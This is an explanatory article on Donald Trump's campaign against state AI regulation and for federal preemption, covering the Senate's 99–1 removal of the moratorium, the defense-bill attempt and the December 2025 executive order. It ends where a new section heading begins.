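# Donald Trump's statements against state AI regulation and for federal preemption

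## State AI laws and the moratorium the Senate removed in July 2025

President Donald Trump says one set of federal rules should govern artificial intelligence instead of separate state laws. In a Truth Social post on November 18, 2025, quoted in Insurance Journal (2025), he asked Congress for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". The following month he signed an executive order targeting state AI laws.

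Between May and July 2025, Republican lawmakers tried to use Trump's main budget bill to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. They first proposed a ten-year moratorium and then shortened it to five years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. There is little documentation of Trump's own role, and much of what people attribute to him comes from his advisers or from one senator's account of a conversation.

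### How federal law overrides state law

US states can legislate on most subjects without federal permission, and several have regulated AI while Congress has passed little legislation on it. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reported nearly 100 state AI laws in July 2025, with nearly 1,000 more in prospect. A company selling one product nationwide may have to comply with many of these laws at once, which is what Trump and the AI industry mean by a "patchwork".

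Under federal preemption, valid federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it or that Congress has chosen to displace. This rests on the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution, which makes the Constitution, treaties and federal statutes "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds the judges of every state to follow them. Congress can preempt state law by stating in a statute that states may not regulate some matter. Courts also find preemption without such a statement when nobody could obey both laws, when the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one, or when Congress has regulated a field so fully that it left the states no room to regulate. If Congress has passed no law on a subject, a state law ordinarily has no federal statute to conflict with.

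A president cannot fill that gap alone, because the Constitution gives the power to make laws to Congress. An executive order instructs federal departments. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman could not seize steel mills by order, because neither a statute nor the Constitution gave him the power. A federal agency can sometimes preempt state law by regulation, but only within the authority Congress has given it.

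Congress can also offer states funds on conditions, and a state that dislikes the conditions can refuse the funds and keep its law. The Senate chose this approach in 2025, whereas the House of Representatives chose outright preemption.

### Colorado's and California's laws

Two state laws come up repeatedly in the dispute. The first is Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024. It covers "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make, or are a substantial factor in, decisions about a person's job, education, loan, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. The act required developers and businesses that use these systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact based on race, sex, age, disability and other protected traits. Developers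 had to document known risks for their customers. Businesses that use the systems had to assess their impact, tell people when AI was involved in a decision, and give anyone who received an unfavorable decision an explanation and a way to appeal. The act was due to apply from February 1, 2026, but legislators delayed it to June 30 and replaced it in 2026.

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, objected to the idea of "impact". He argued that developers could comply only by building in a "DEI layer" (for diversity, equity and inclusion) to suppress outputs that might affect protected groups unequally, and he called the result "woke AI", according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The duty applies to consequential decisions, not everything a model writes, so the objection is strongest for a company whose general-purpose model is used in someone else's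 hiring or lending product.

California's Senate Bill 53 addresses catastrophic risks from AI, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and they face fines of up to $1 million per violation. All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and they may not punish whistleblowers. The bill was still a proposal when Congress debated the moratorium. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. If the House's version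 of the moratorium had become law, California could have passed SB 53 but could not have enforced it.

### The House ban and the Senate's broadband condition

The House Energy and Commerce Committee advanced the moratorium on May 13, 2025, according to a legislative tracker at Tech Policy Press. The House passed it on May 22 as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. Route Fifty's *House-passed budget bill includes state AI moratorium* (2025) recorded the vote as 215 to 214. The House version would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce, as quoted in the law firm Proskauer's *Big Beautiful Bill Leaves AI Regulation to States and Localities for Now*. It would therefore have blocked enforcement of existing laws as well as future ones.

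Republicans were passing that bill through reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets a measure pass without the 60 votes most Senate legislation needs. The Byrd Rule bars provisions that are not mainly about the budget from such bills, and a flat ban on state laws was clearly vulnerable to it. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on federal money, as Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now* explained. His June 5 text kept the ban at ten years but tied it to $500 million in new money for the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program (BEAD), the federal fund for extending internet access. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on whether provisions follow the rule, found that this version did.

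Senators disagreed about how much money a state could lose. Cruz said that a later revision restricted only states that drew on the new $500 million. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, said that it held the whole $42 billion program "hostage", as The Sun Malaysia's *US Congress battle over state AI regulations heats up* reported. The wording that Cruz brought to the floor on June 30, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), helps explain the disagreement. Only a state that accepted some of the new money had to pause its AI laws. But if that state then broke the pause, federal officials could cancel "grant funds awarded" to it, a phrase that is not limited to the new $500 million. A state could avoid this risk by declining the new money.

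AI companies disagreed about putting broadband funds at stake, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). One company that favored Cruz's approach argued that states would be more cautious about costly AI mandates if they risked losing grants.

### The arguments over a pause

Supporters of the moratorium started with the cost of complying with different state laws. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told Cruz at a hearing in May that it was "very difficult to imagine" how his company would comply with 50 different sets of regulation, according to the Associated Press report *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025). Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, warned that a patchwork of laws would "crush startups", in *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, a collection of endorsements published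 by Cruz's committee. Supporters also constantly brought up competition with China. The R Street Institute argued in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* that even a five-year pause would let Congress work out a sensible policy with the states before conflicting rules set in.

R Street did not estimate the cost of compliance, and its figure of over 1,000 AI-related laws seems to include bills as well as statutes, if Reason's count is right. In July 2025 nobody was yet complying with 50 state regimes, and the worry was mostly about what states might do next. That worry could still be reasonable, because companies plan around pending bills too.

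Opposition to the moratorium was unusually broad. Inside Privacy listed 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's press secretary in his first term, led the governors' letter. On the populist right, Steve Bannon and the lawyer Mike Davis also opposed the moratorium, as did members of the conservative House Freedom Caucus (Axios, 2025). Some of them objected on states' rights grounds. The most influential objection was that Congress was proposing to suspend state protections before it had written any of its own. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, said on the Senate floor that Congress had not passed an online privacy law, the NO FAKES Act against unauthorized digital replicas of people, or the COPIED Act on marking AI-generated content. Andrews, in *US Senate abandons proposed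 state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, noted one exception, a federal measure on sexually explicit deepfakes.

Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who has sued the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself, wrote to lawmakers that a moratorium would leave AI companies with "no rules and no accountability". But according to R Street's reading of the text, laws that apply to everyone, such as those on fraud, civil rights and product recalls, would still have applied to AI. States would have lost the power to enforce rules written specifically for AI, and supporters and opponents disagreed about whether the general laws were enough on their own.

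### The five-year compromise

Blackburn had planned an amendment to delete the moratorium, but on June 29 she announced a deal with Cruz instead. The Hill's *GOP senators reach deal on AI regulation ban* reported that the pause would last five years and apply to states that wanted a share of the $500 million. The deal would exempt state laws on unfair or deceptive practices, children's online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. The last exemption mattered to Tennessee, whose ELVIS Act, championed by the Nashville music industry, restricts AI imitation of an artist's voice.

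The exemptions protected a state law only if it was "generally applicable" and dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". Critics thought this condition weakened the exemptions considerably, since a company could argue in court that almost any child-safety rule unduly burdened its system. Andrews reported that the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, expected so much litigation that a different kind of patchwork might result. Cantwell called the provision "Section 230 on steroids", after the federal law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post.

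R Street rejected that reading and instead expected states to stretch the exemption to regulate AI under other names. It also observed that the new wording essentially clarified "what was already true", because the earlier text had also exempted generally applicable laws. By this supporter's account, Blackburn had won a shorter pause but little new protection.

Blackburn withdrew from the deal about a day after announcing it. *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) reproduces her statement, which called the language "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". She added that until Congress passed the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy framework, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens". She objected to displacing state laws before those federal laws existed, not to preemption itself, and in the same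 statement she described the federal laws she wanted as "preemptive".

### The vote of 99 to 1

In an overnight session, after 4 a.m. on Tuesday, July 1, Cruz told the Senate that the deal would have "passed easily" had the other side not backed out. He blamed "outside interests", including China, Newsom and a teachers' union leader, but did not mention the Republican governors and attorneys general who had fought the measure. He then withdrew the five-year amendment. He said many colleagues would prefer not to vote on the matter and suggested that the Senate use a voice vote, which records no names, to adopt Blackburn's amendment deleting the whole section. Blackburn asked for a roll call.

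By that point the moratorium had no prospect of surviving, and voting to keep it would only have given a senator's opponents material for a campaign advertisement. Even Cruz, who had written the provision, voted to remove it. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed the budget bill as a whole, voted to keep it. The vote therefore shows that the Senate would not keep the moratorium in that bill on that night, but it is poor evidence that 99 senators opposed preemption, or even a five-year pause.

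Real support was probably much closer to even. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, and Andrews counted four Republican senators, including Blackburn, who had openly opposed the moratorium from the start. If every Democrat and independent had voted against Cruz's amendment, three Republican defections would have produced a tie for Vice President JD Vance to break, and a fourth would have defeated it. Blackburn's change of mind may have been decisive. Cruz's claim of an easy win remains untested, and The Hill had doubted whether the deal satisfied other critics such as Senators Josh Hawley and Ron Johnson. The House was another obstacle, because Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia and other Republicans there refused to back a final bill that contained the AI language. Even without that language, the bill passed the House on July 3 by only 218 to 214.

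### What Trump said about the moratorium

Searches found no post, speech or interview in which Trump addressed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, though he praised the budget bill that contained it many times. After the House vote he called the bill "arguably the most significant piece of Legislation that will ever be signed", but he was referring to the whole package of tax cuts, border money and military spending, in which the AI clause was a small item. The Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2025) of May 21 strongly supported the House bill, including the moratorium, without mentioning AI. The office's second statement, issued on June 28 about the Senate version, did not mention AI either.

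Trump's officials said more about the moratorium than he did, though they did not all agree. Sacks called it the "correct small government position", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick endorsed it as an end to "the chaos of 50 different state laws". Vance was less enthusiastic on a June 7 podcast, which Media Matters' *Theo Von calls AI provision in GOP's One Big Beautiful Bill* transcribed. He doubted that the provision would reach the final bill and said "I can kind of go both ways on this". He added that he did not want California's progressive regulations to control AI.

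The closest evidence of Trump's own view is in Cruz's speech on the night of the vote, printed in the Congressional Record. Cruz told the Senate that he had talked with Trump the evening before and that Trump had called the deal "a terrific agreement". This account is second-hand, and Cruz was explaining a defeat and had reason to invoke the president. The remark also concerned the five-year compromise with its exemptions, so it does not show that Trump endorsed the ten-year ban. It is consistent with what Trump said publicly later that month and afterwards, and there is no particular reason to think Cruz invented it.

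Trump did not make the moratorium a condition of signing the bill. In his *Statement on Senate Passage of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025), issued hours after the Senate removed the AI provision, he said that "everyone got a major policy win", and he signed the bill without it on July 4. Representative Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, whose committee had advanced the original ban, promised to keep working to preempt state law.

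## Trump's public case for one federal standard, July to December 2025

Nineteen days after signing the budget bill without the moratorium, Trump argued for preemption himself. He did so again in two posts and a speech in November and in another post in December. His reasons hardly changed, but his plan did. In July he named no bill, in November he asked Congress to use the annual defense bill, and in December he said he would sign an executive order.

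### The July 23 speech and the AI Action Plan

Trump spoke on July 23 at an AI summit in Washington that Sacks organized with his All-In podcast colleagues. Cruz was in the audience, as were Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and other technology executives. According to the transcript in Rev's *Trump AI Action Plan*, Trump called for "a single federal standard, not 50 different states regulating this industry". He said people had warned him backstage that this was unpopular.

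If companies had to operate under 50 sets of laws, Trump said, "the most restrictive state of all will be the one that rules", and a "crazy governor" could put them out of business. He wanted a "common sense federal standard that supersedes all states", which he said would also spare companies "litigation with 43 states at one time", a number he did not explain. He cited California's car emissions rules as a precedent, saying he had "just terminated" them. Congress had passed resolutions revoking the federal waivers behind those rules, and Trump had signed them in June.

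He also said more than once that he wanted some regulation, so long as it was "smart", but he did not say what it should require.

The AI Action Plan, which the White House released the same day, was more cautious than the speech in that it did not propose a standard that would override state law. It proposed that federal agencies with discretionary AI funds consider a state's AI rules when awarding money, and limit funding where those rules might make the funding less effective. This resembled Cruz's broadband condition, except that agencies would act under existing law. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, cited the plan's phrase "states with burdensome AI regulations" as a sign that blocking state laws remained a priority for the administration. But the plan accepted that states could pass prudent laws that did not unduly restrict innovation. It did not define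 "burdensome", so a state could not tell from the plan which of its laws might reduce its funding.

### The November posts and the Saudi investment forum

On November 18 Trump published two similar posts on Truth Social. In both he praised AI investment for making the economy the "HOTTEST" in the world, complained of "overregulation by the States" and demanded "one Federal Standard". In one, reproduced in Axios' *Trump backs ban on state AI laws*, he promised to do this "in a way that protects children AND prevents censorship!" In the other, quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *Trump warns against AI ‘overregulation’, backs one federal US standard* (2025), he warned that China would otherwise "easily catch us in the AI race" and told Congress to "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill". The NDAA, or National Defense Authorization Act, is the annual defense bill, and members often try to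 attach unrelated measures to it because Congress almost always passes it.

The next day Trump spoke to executives and investors at the US-Saudi Investment Forum in Washington. He promised a "one-approval process" with "one approving body, not 50", according to the official transcript, GovInfo's *Remarks at the United States-Saudi Investment Forum* (2025). He said that some "very well-meaning Senators" thought every state should have a right to approve, and added, "We're not going to do that". From the stage he asked Huang whether he was happy with this, and said, "If Jensen is happy, I'm happy."

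### The attempt through the defense bill

The campaign in Congress had begun before Trump's posts. Sullivan reported in *Trump urges Congress to block state-level AI regulation* that White House staff had been lobbying members for several weeks. Bussey (2025) reported in *Trump calls for federal AI standards, end to state 'patchwork' regulations* that House Majority Leader Steve Scalise had said on November 17 that Republican leaders might use the defense bill to prevent "regulatory chaos". Sacks led the push, and Meta, OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz favored preemption, according to Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

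It was never clear what the provision would contain, as Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) pointed out. Sullivan's sources described one version that would have exempted AI companies from state laws for up to five years if they agreed to federal standards on transparency and child safety. That would have been a significant change from the summer's moratorium, which contained no federal standards.

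Representative Mike Rogers of Alabama, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, opposed the addition on procedural grounds. He said that, by custom, unrelated items go into the defense bill only when the senior Republican and senior Democrat on the relevant committees in each chamber, known as the "four corners," agree. They had not agreed, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI regulation ban eludes White House despite defense bill push*. The custom in effect gave Democrats a veto, and they were ready to use it. Senator Jack Reed of Rhode Island, the top Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, dismissed the proposal as a giveaway to Big Tech. Senator Edward Markey's office published a letter in which he and Senator Elizabeth Warren urged Democrats to oppose the whole defense bill if it contained the moratorium. Over 200 state legislators also wrote to Congress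 in opposition, according to The Washington Stand, a conservative Christian outlet.

On December 2 Scalise told reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption. Senate Majority Leader John Thune said the same day that the White House was still looking for a version that "preserves states' rights", but that both sides were "kind of dug in". Negotiators released the final text on December 7 without preemption. This second attempt did not get as far as the first, which had passed the House. But neither chamber voted on it, and Rogers objected to the procedure, so its failure does not show how many members opposed the policy.

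Trump responded the next day, writing, "I will be doing a ONE RULE Executive Order this week," according to Roll Call's *Trump pledges executive action to counter state AI laws*. He argued that state-by-state regulation would never work because companies would need "50 Approvals every time they want to do something". He also claimed that the United States was "beating ALL COUNTRIES" in AI but would not stay ahead for long with "50 States, many of them bad actors" involved in the rules, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Pushes For ‘One Rule’ To Govern AI*. He signed the order on December 11.

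### Republican opposition

Republicans who opposed Trump on preemption had different reasons, and no single concession would have satisfied them all. Marjorie Taylor Greene wrote that states must keep "the right to regulate and make laws on AI and anything else", a constitutional objection that rules out preemption however good the federal law is. Josh Hawley was mainly worried about children, and had said in October that it was "crazy" to override states that protect them from online exploitation and deepfake pornography. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota wanted state laws to stand at least until a national standard existed, and thought Congress could borrow some of the states' ideas. Hawley and Rounds could perhaps have accepted a strict enough federal law.

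Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida opposed the plan on the same day as Trump's posts. He called it a "subsidy to Big Tech" and said it would stop states from acting against censorship of political speech, apps that prey on children, violations of intellectual property and data centers' use of power and water. In December he presented his own AI regulation proposal, according to the Washington Examiner's *DeSantis rolls out AI regulation proposal as Trump warns states*. Two more Republican governors, Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and Spencer Cox of Utah, opposed preemption, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Divide Florida Republicans and Trump Administration*.

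According to Nusca's *Top Republicans reject Trump proposal to ban state AI regulation* (2025), DeSantis, Hawley, Sanders and others complained, in essence, that Trump had abandoned his base for Big Tech. Steve Bannon blamed Sacks instead. After Trump signed the order, Bannon told a reporter that Sacks had "face-planted twice" trying to get "AI Amnesty" through Congress and now "completely misleads the President on preemption", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025). Blaming Sacks let Bannon attack the policy without attacking Trump, but it is not evidence that Sacks misled Trump, who had been publicly arguing for a single federal standard since July.

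Opponents also cited public opinion. A letter to congressional leaders from Representative Matsui's office (2025) referred to a Gallup survey in which 80% of adults, including 79% of Republicans, wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security. This is evidence against having no rules, but it doesn't settle whether the rules should be state or federal.

### Investment and growth

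Trump argued on economic grounds that differing state rules slow the investment behind American growth, so Congress should replace them with one set. Amy Bos of NetChoice, a technology trade group, called the patchwork of state rules a "compliance nightmare". The December order (Federal Register, 2025) adds that the burden falls hardest on start-ups. Trump had also raised this concern in July, when he warned that too much regulation would "kill the source of American genius".

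An obvious objection to Trump's case is that heavy investment in AI evidently coexisted with busy state legislatures. Trump himself said in the July speech that Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft were investing at least $320 billion that year in data centers and other AI infrastructure. Lawmakers in all 50 states introduced AI bills in 2025, and 40 states enacted some, according to LexisNexis (2025).

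Supporters can reply that these four companies can best afford lawyers, and that nobody can count the start-ups that never launched. Colorado's law and California's SB 53 had also not yet taken effect, so 2025 was a weak test. These are fair points, but they turn the argument into a forecast of future costs, which Trump did not estimate.

### "50 Approvals"

The main state laws do not require companies to get permission before releasing a model, though if 50 governments did require it, the case for a single approval would be very strong. Between them, California's SB 53 and Colorado's 2024 act called for disclosures, incident reports and impact assessments. New York's RAISE Act, a safety bill that the governor had not yet signed when Trump posted, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but it did not make them ask the state first.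 The White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes the patchwork as one of "rules, disclosures, and reporting requirements" and does not mention approvals.

Trump may have meant building permits. The Washington Times (2025) took his "one-approval process" to cover data centers, which do need permits, and much of his Saudi forum speech was about getting power plants and factories approved quickly. Even then, the number is wrong, because a company building in Texas does not need a permit from Ohio.

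A looser reading is more plausible. A company's lawyers may have to check a new product against the rules of every state where it will be sold, and to an engineer waiting to release it, that could feel much like seeking approval. But this is the burden of compliance again, and it is smaller than the burden of a licensing system in which any state could refuse.

### The strictest state

Trump's claim about the most restrictive state is probably his best argument. A developer usually releases one model nationwide and has little reason to build a weaker or differently tested version for each state. If California requires a safety framework, the developer writes it once and people everywhere can read it. California's voters and governor have then influenced a product used in Tennessee, whose residents have no vote in California. The fact sheet draws the political conclusion that the most restrictive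 states "should not be allowed to dictate national AI policy".

But a state law's reach depends on what it regulates. A rule about how a model is trained affects everyone who uses the model, while a right to appeal an automated hiring decision can be limited to applicants in Colorado.

The argument is also hard to reconcile with the complaint about a patchwork. If every company follows the strictest state, they all face one standard in practice, even if Trump dislikes it. The two complaints are compatible only when state rules differ in kind, so that following California's does nothing to satisfy Colorado's. Those two laws do differ in kind, since California's deals with catastrophic risk and Colorado's with discrimination, but a company that follows both does not face 48 more like them.

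A single federal standard would remove the danger of a hostile governor, but a hostile president could then do more damage, because no state could take a different approach. Trump came close to admitting this problem at the Saudi forum when he said, "Hopefully, you have the right President". Supporters of preemption can answer that the whole country at least elects the president.

### "Woke AI"

In the November posts, Trump accused some states of trying to "embed DEI ideology into AI models" and asked readers, "Remember Black George Washington?" He was referring to February 2024, when Google's Gemini produced images of Black people as American founders and made similar errors with other historical figures. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people and said it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where that made no sense.

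Google made the design choice itself, and Governor Polis did not sign Colorado's law until three months after the incident. The incident is relevant to the argument because it shows that a company's attempt to avoid bias can produce false results, but no state law forced Google to make that attempt.

The order makes the argument more carefully than Trump did, saying that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid a differential impact on protected groups. This could happen if an accurate lending model rejected one group more often and a developer worried about liability adjusted its scores. But the act covered important decisions about people, such as loans and jobs, not pictures of George Washington. It also had not yet applied to anyone, so it had not forced any false results.

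DeSantis's objection is awkward for Trump because the two are on the same side of the culture war. A governor who thinks AI companies censor conservatives may want a state law against it, and broad preemption could block that law too. Trump promised that his federal standard would prevent censorship, but he did not say how.

### China

Trump's warning that China would "easily catch us" was harder to reconcile with his other remarks that week. On November 18, the day of the posts, he said the United States was "leading by a lot", and he said it again at the Saudi forum. A large lead gives a country less reason to hurry. Still, the statements do not strictly contradict each other, because a country can lose a large lead, as Trump himself said in December.

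*Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI* (Tuquero, 2026) rated his boast half true because experts put the gap between the two countries' models at a few months. A gap that small makes his worry more reasonable than his boast. Still, the factors Tuquero listed were chips, where America was well ahead, and talent and electricity, where China had advantages. State AI laws may matter too, but Trump offered no evidence that they mattered as much.

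Huang had given the China argument some authority. He told the Financial Times earlier in November that "China is going to win the AI race", then wrote that China was "nanoseconds behind", as Quartz reported. According to Sullivan, Huang thought China's streamlined regulation gave it an advantage. He was also selling chips and had an interest in how Washington regulated the industry.

In one respect, China regulates AI more strictly than any American state. Since 2023 it has required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register with the national internet regulator. This weakens the suggestion in the fact sheet that American companies face restrictions their foreign competitors do not. It weakens Trump's own argument less, because China's system is much closer to "one approving body" than America's is.

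### What the federal standard would contain

Trump said very little about what the federal standard would require. Between July and December 2025, he called it "common sense", said its rules should be "smart", and promised that it would protect children and prevent censorship. He did not say whether developers would have to test their models, report accidents, or take responsibility for harm, or which state laws would remain in force.

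The omission mattered in Congress because several of his critics were asking what would replace the state laws. A national standard as strict as California's would address most complaints about a patchwork but few about regulation. A standard with no real duties would do the reverse, and would come close to the moratorium the Senate had already rejected. Trump's statements were compatible with either. His December 8 post did not settle the matter, and Roll Call observed that it left unclear whether the coming order would set a national standard at all.

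## The executive order of December 11, 2025

A six-page draft of the order leaked three weeks before Trump signed it, under the blunter title "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy". The administration circulated the draft on November 19, according to *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws* (Hendrix, 2025), so officials had a fallback ready while Republican leaders were still trying to preempt state laws through the defense bill.

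The draft, reproduced in *Rumored Trump EO*, gave agencies nearly the same instructions as the final order but had a more hostile tone. It said SB 53 rested on a "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose catastrophic risk. It blamed such laws on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy", meaning people who stoke fear of AI to obtain rules that favor them. The signed order omits both passages, keeps the complaint about Colorado, and adds a list of subjects that the proposed federal bill should leave to the states. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, thought the changes lowered the chance of an attack on SB 53 from "virtually certain" to "merely probable".

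### Trump's remarks at the signing

Trump signed the order in the Oval Office with Cruz, Lutnick, Sacks and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent present. According to *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025), he said AI developers needed "a central source of approval" and could not go to California, New York and Illinois. He called Illinois's governor "a totally unreasonable person". He also said, "Frankly, you can have disapproval too, but it's one source" (*Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation*, Bloomberg Government, 2025).

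Trump again compared the United States with China, which he said had "a central source of approval", and added, "I don't think they have any approval. They just go and build." The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs executive order limiting state regulation of AI* (2025) also quotes him as saying, "I didn't have to be briefed on this." This remark fits poorly with Bannon's claim that Sacks had misled Trump, though it shows only that Trump was confident.

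Will Scharf, the White House staff secretary, said the order would "ensure that AI can operate within a single national framework", as reported in States Newsroom's *Trump signs order intended to block states from regulating AI* (2025). That was the goal, but the order itself mostly assigns work to agencies. It does not give any federal office the power to approve or reject AI models, or exempt any company from state requirements.

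### What the order tells agencies to do

The official text is in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its main instructions and deadlines are:

| Section | Who must act | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney General | Set up the AI Litigation Task Force | 30 days (January 10, 2026) |
| 4 | Commerce Secretary | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | 90 days (March 11, 2026) |
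| 5(a) | Commerce Secretary | Issue a notice denying some BEAD money to states with listed laws | 90 days (March 11, 2026) |
| 5(b) | All agencies | Review whether other grants can carry similar conditions | None |
| 6 | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Open a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard | 90 days after Commerce publishes its list |
| 7 | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Issue a statement on state laws that alter "truthful outputs" | 90 days (March 11, 2026) |
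| 8 | Two White House advisers | Draft a bill to preempt state AI laws | None |

Section 2 sets a policy of American "global AI dominance through a minimally burdensome national policy framework". The Task Force's only job is to challenge state AI laws inconsistent with that policy. It can argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, is preempted by existing federal regulations, or is "otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment". Attorney General Pam Bondi created the Task Force on January 9, 2026, according to the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026).

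The order does not define "onerous", and almost any AI law imposes some burden, so the Commerce Department has wide discretion over which state laws to list. But it must include laws that require models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. It may also identify state laws that promote innovation.

A state with a law on the list of onerous laws would lose access to its remaining "non-deployment" BEAD money, which is for purposes other than building broadband networks. Bullock estimated that this money totals $21 billion or more nationally, about half of the program. For other grants, agencies must determine whether they can require a state either not to pass a conflicting law or to sign a binding agreement not to enforce one while it receives the money.

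The FCC's deadline depends on Commerce's work. If Commerce never publishes its list, the 90 days never begin.

### What the exemptions cover

Under Section 8, the two advisers may not propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, AI computing and data center infrastructure, a state government's own purchase and use of AI, or "other topics as shall be determined". Despite the infrastructure exemption, the bill may include general permitting reforms, which could override some state rules on where and how companies build.

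These exemptions apply only to the proposed bill, and they do not bind Congress. The order still lets the Task Force sue over a child safety law and lets Commerce put such a law on its list, which could cost the state broadband money.

Sacks promised more than this at the signing, saying of children's safety, "we're not pushing back on that". Officials may keep that promise, since they choose which laws to challenge, but a state could not enforce it in court because, under Section 9, the order creates no legal rights against the federal government. Bullock also pointed out that "child safety" is a loose category and that states could rewrite many of the laws the White House dislikes to fit it.

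### Why state laws remain in force

The order gives instructions only to federal officials. No section blocks states from enacting or enforcing AI laws, although Arroyo (2025), in *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*, described the order as "blocking the enactment and enforcement" of a patchwork of state rules. To stop a state law from applying, the administration needs a court ruling, a valid federal regulation, an act of Congress or the state's agreement.

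DeSantis likewise said he was not concerned about the order "because it doesn't apply against the states directly", according to Axios' *Why Trump's AI executive order could crumble in court* (2025). In *President Trump’s Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws*, the law firm Gibson Dunn advised businesses to plan to keep complying with state AI laws.

The order could still influence states without overriding their laws. A legislature may drop a bill to avoid a federal lawsuit or the loss of a grant, even if the state would eventually win in court. Alexandra Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology said the order was "designed to chill state-level action".

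### The Commerce Clause argument

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states. Courts have inferred from this that states may not discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it excessively, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. Lawyers call this rule the dormant Commerce Clause. The rule appeals to the administration because it requires no federal AI statute.

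The order asserts that state laws sometimes "impermissibly regulate beyond State borders", which resembles Trump's complaint about the strictest state. Supporters rely on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), in which the Supreme Court said that even a law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike is invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had made this argument against state AI laws in September 2025.

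*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) makes the argument much harder to defend. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs born to very tightly confined sows, wherever the farm was. Nearly all pork sold in the state came from elsewhere, so producers argued that California was regulating farms in other states. The Supreme Court rejected their challenge, holding that a law's practical effects outside the state do not by themselves make it invalid. It emphasized that the doctrine is mainly aimed at discrimination in favor of local businesses.

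State AI laws generally apply to local and outside companies alike. Jed Stiglitz of Cornell University told Axios that it was "difficult" to see discrimination as the purpose of rules motivated by concerns about safety, consumer protection and bias. But six of the nine justices in *Ross* supported keeping some form of the *Pike* test, so the Justice Department could still try to prove that a particular law's burden on interstate commerce far outweighs its local benefits. It would need evidence about that law, not just a count of the AI bills states have introduced.

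An essay published by the Harvard Law Review argues that the order relies on outdated assumptions, because modern platforms can adapt their products to each jurisdiction's laws. This argument is more convincing for rules about hiring tools than for rules about how developers train models.

The federal government may also have trouble bringing these cases. Mondaq's *White House Issues One Rule Executive Order to Curb State AI Regulation* explained that the plaintiffs are usually businesses that can show a financial injury, so states would probably argue that the Justice Department lacks standing.

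The Task Force's other named argument, that existing federal regulations preempt state laws, had little to support it when Trump signed the order. As late as March 2026, Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) found no significant federal legislation or regulation of AI.

### Compelled disclosure and the First Amendment

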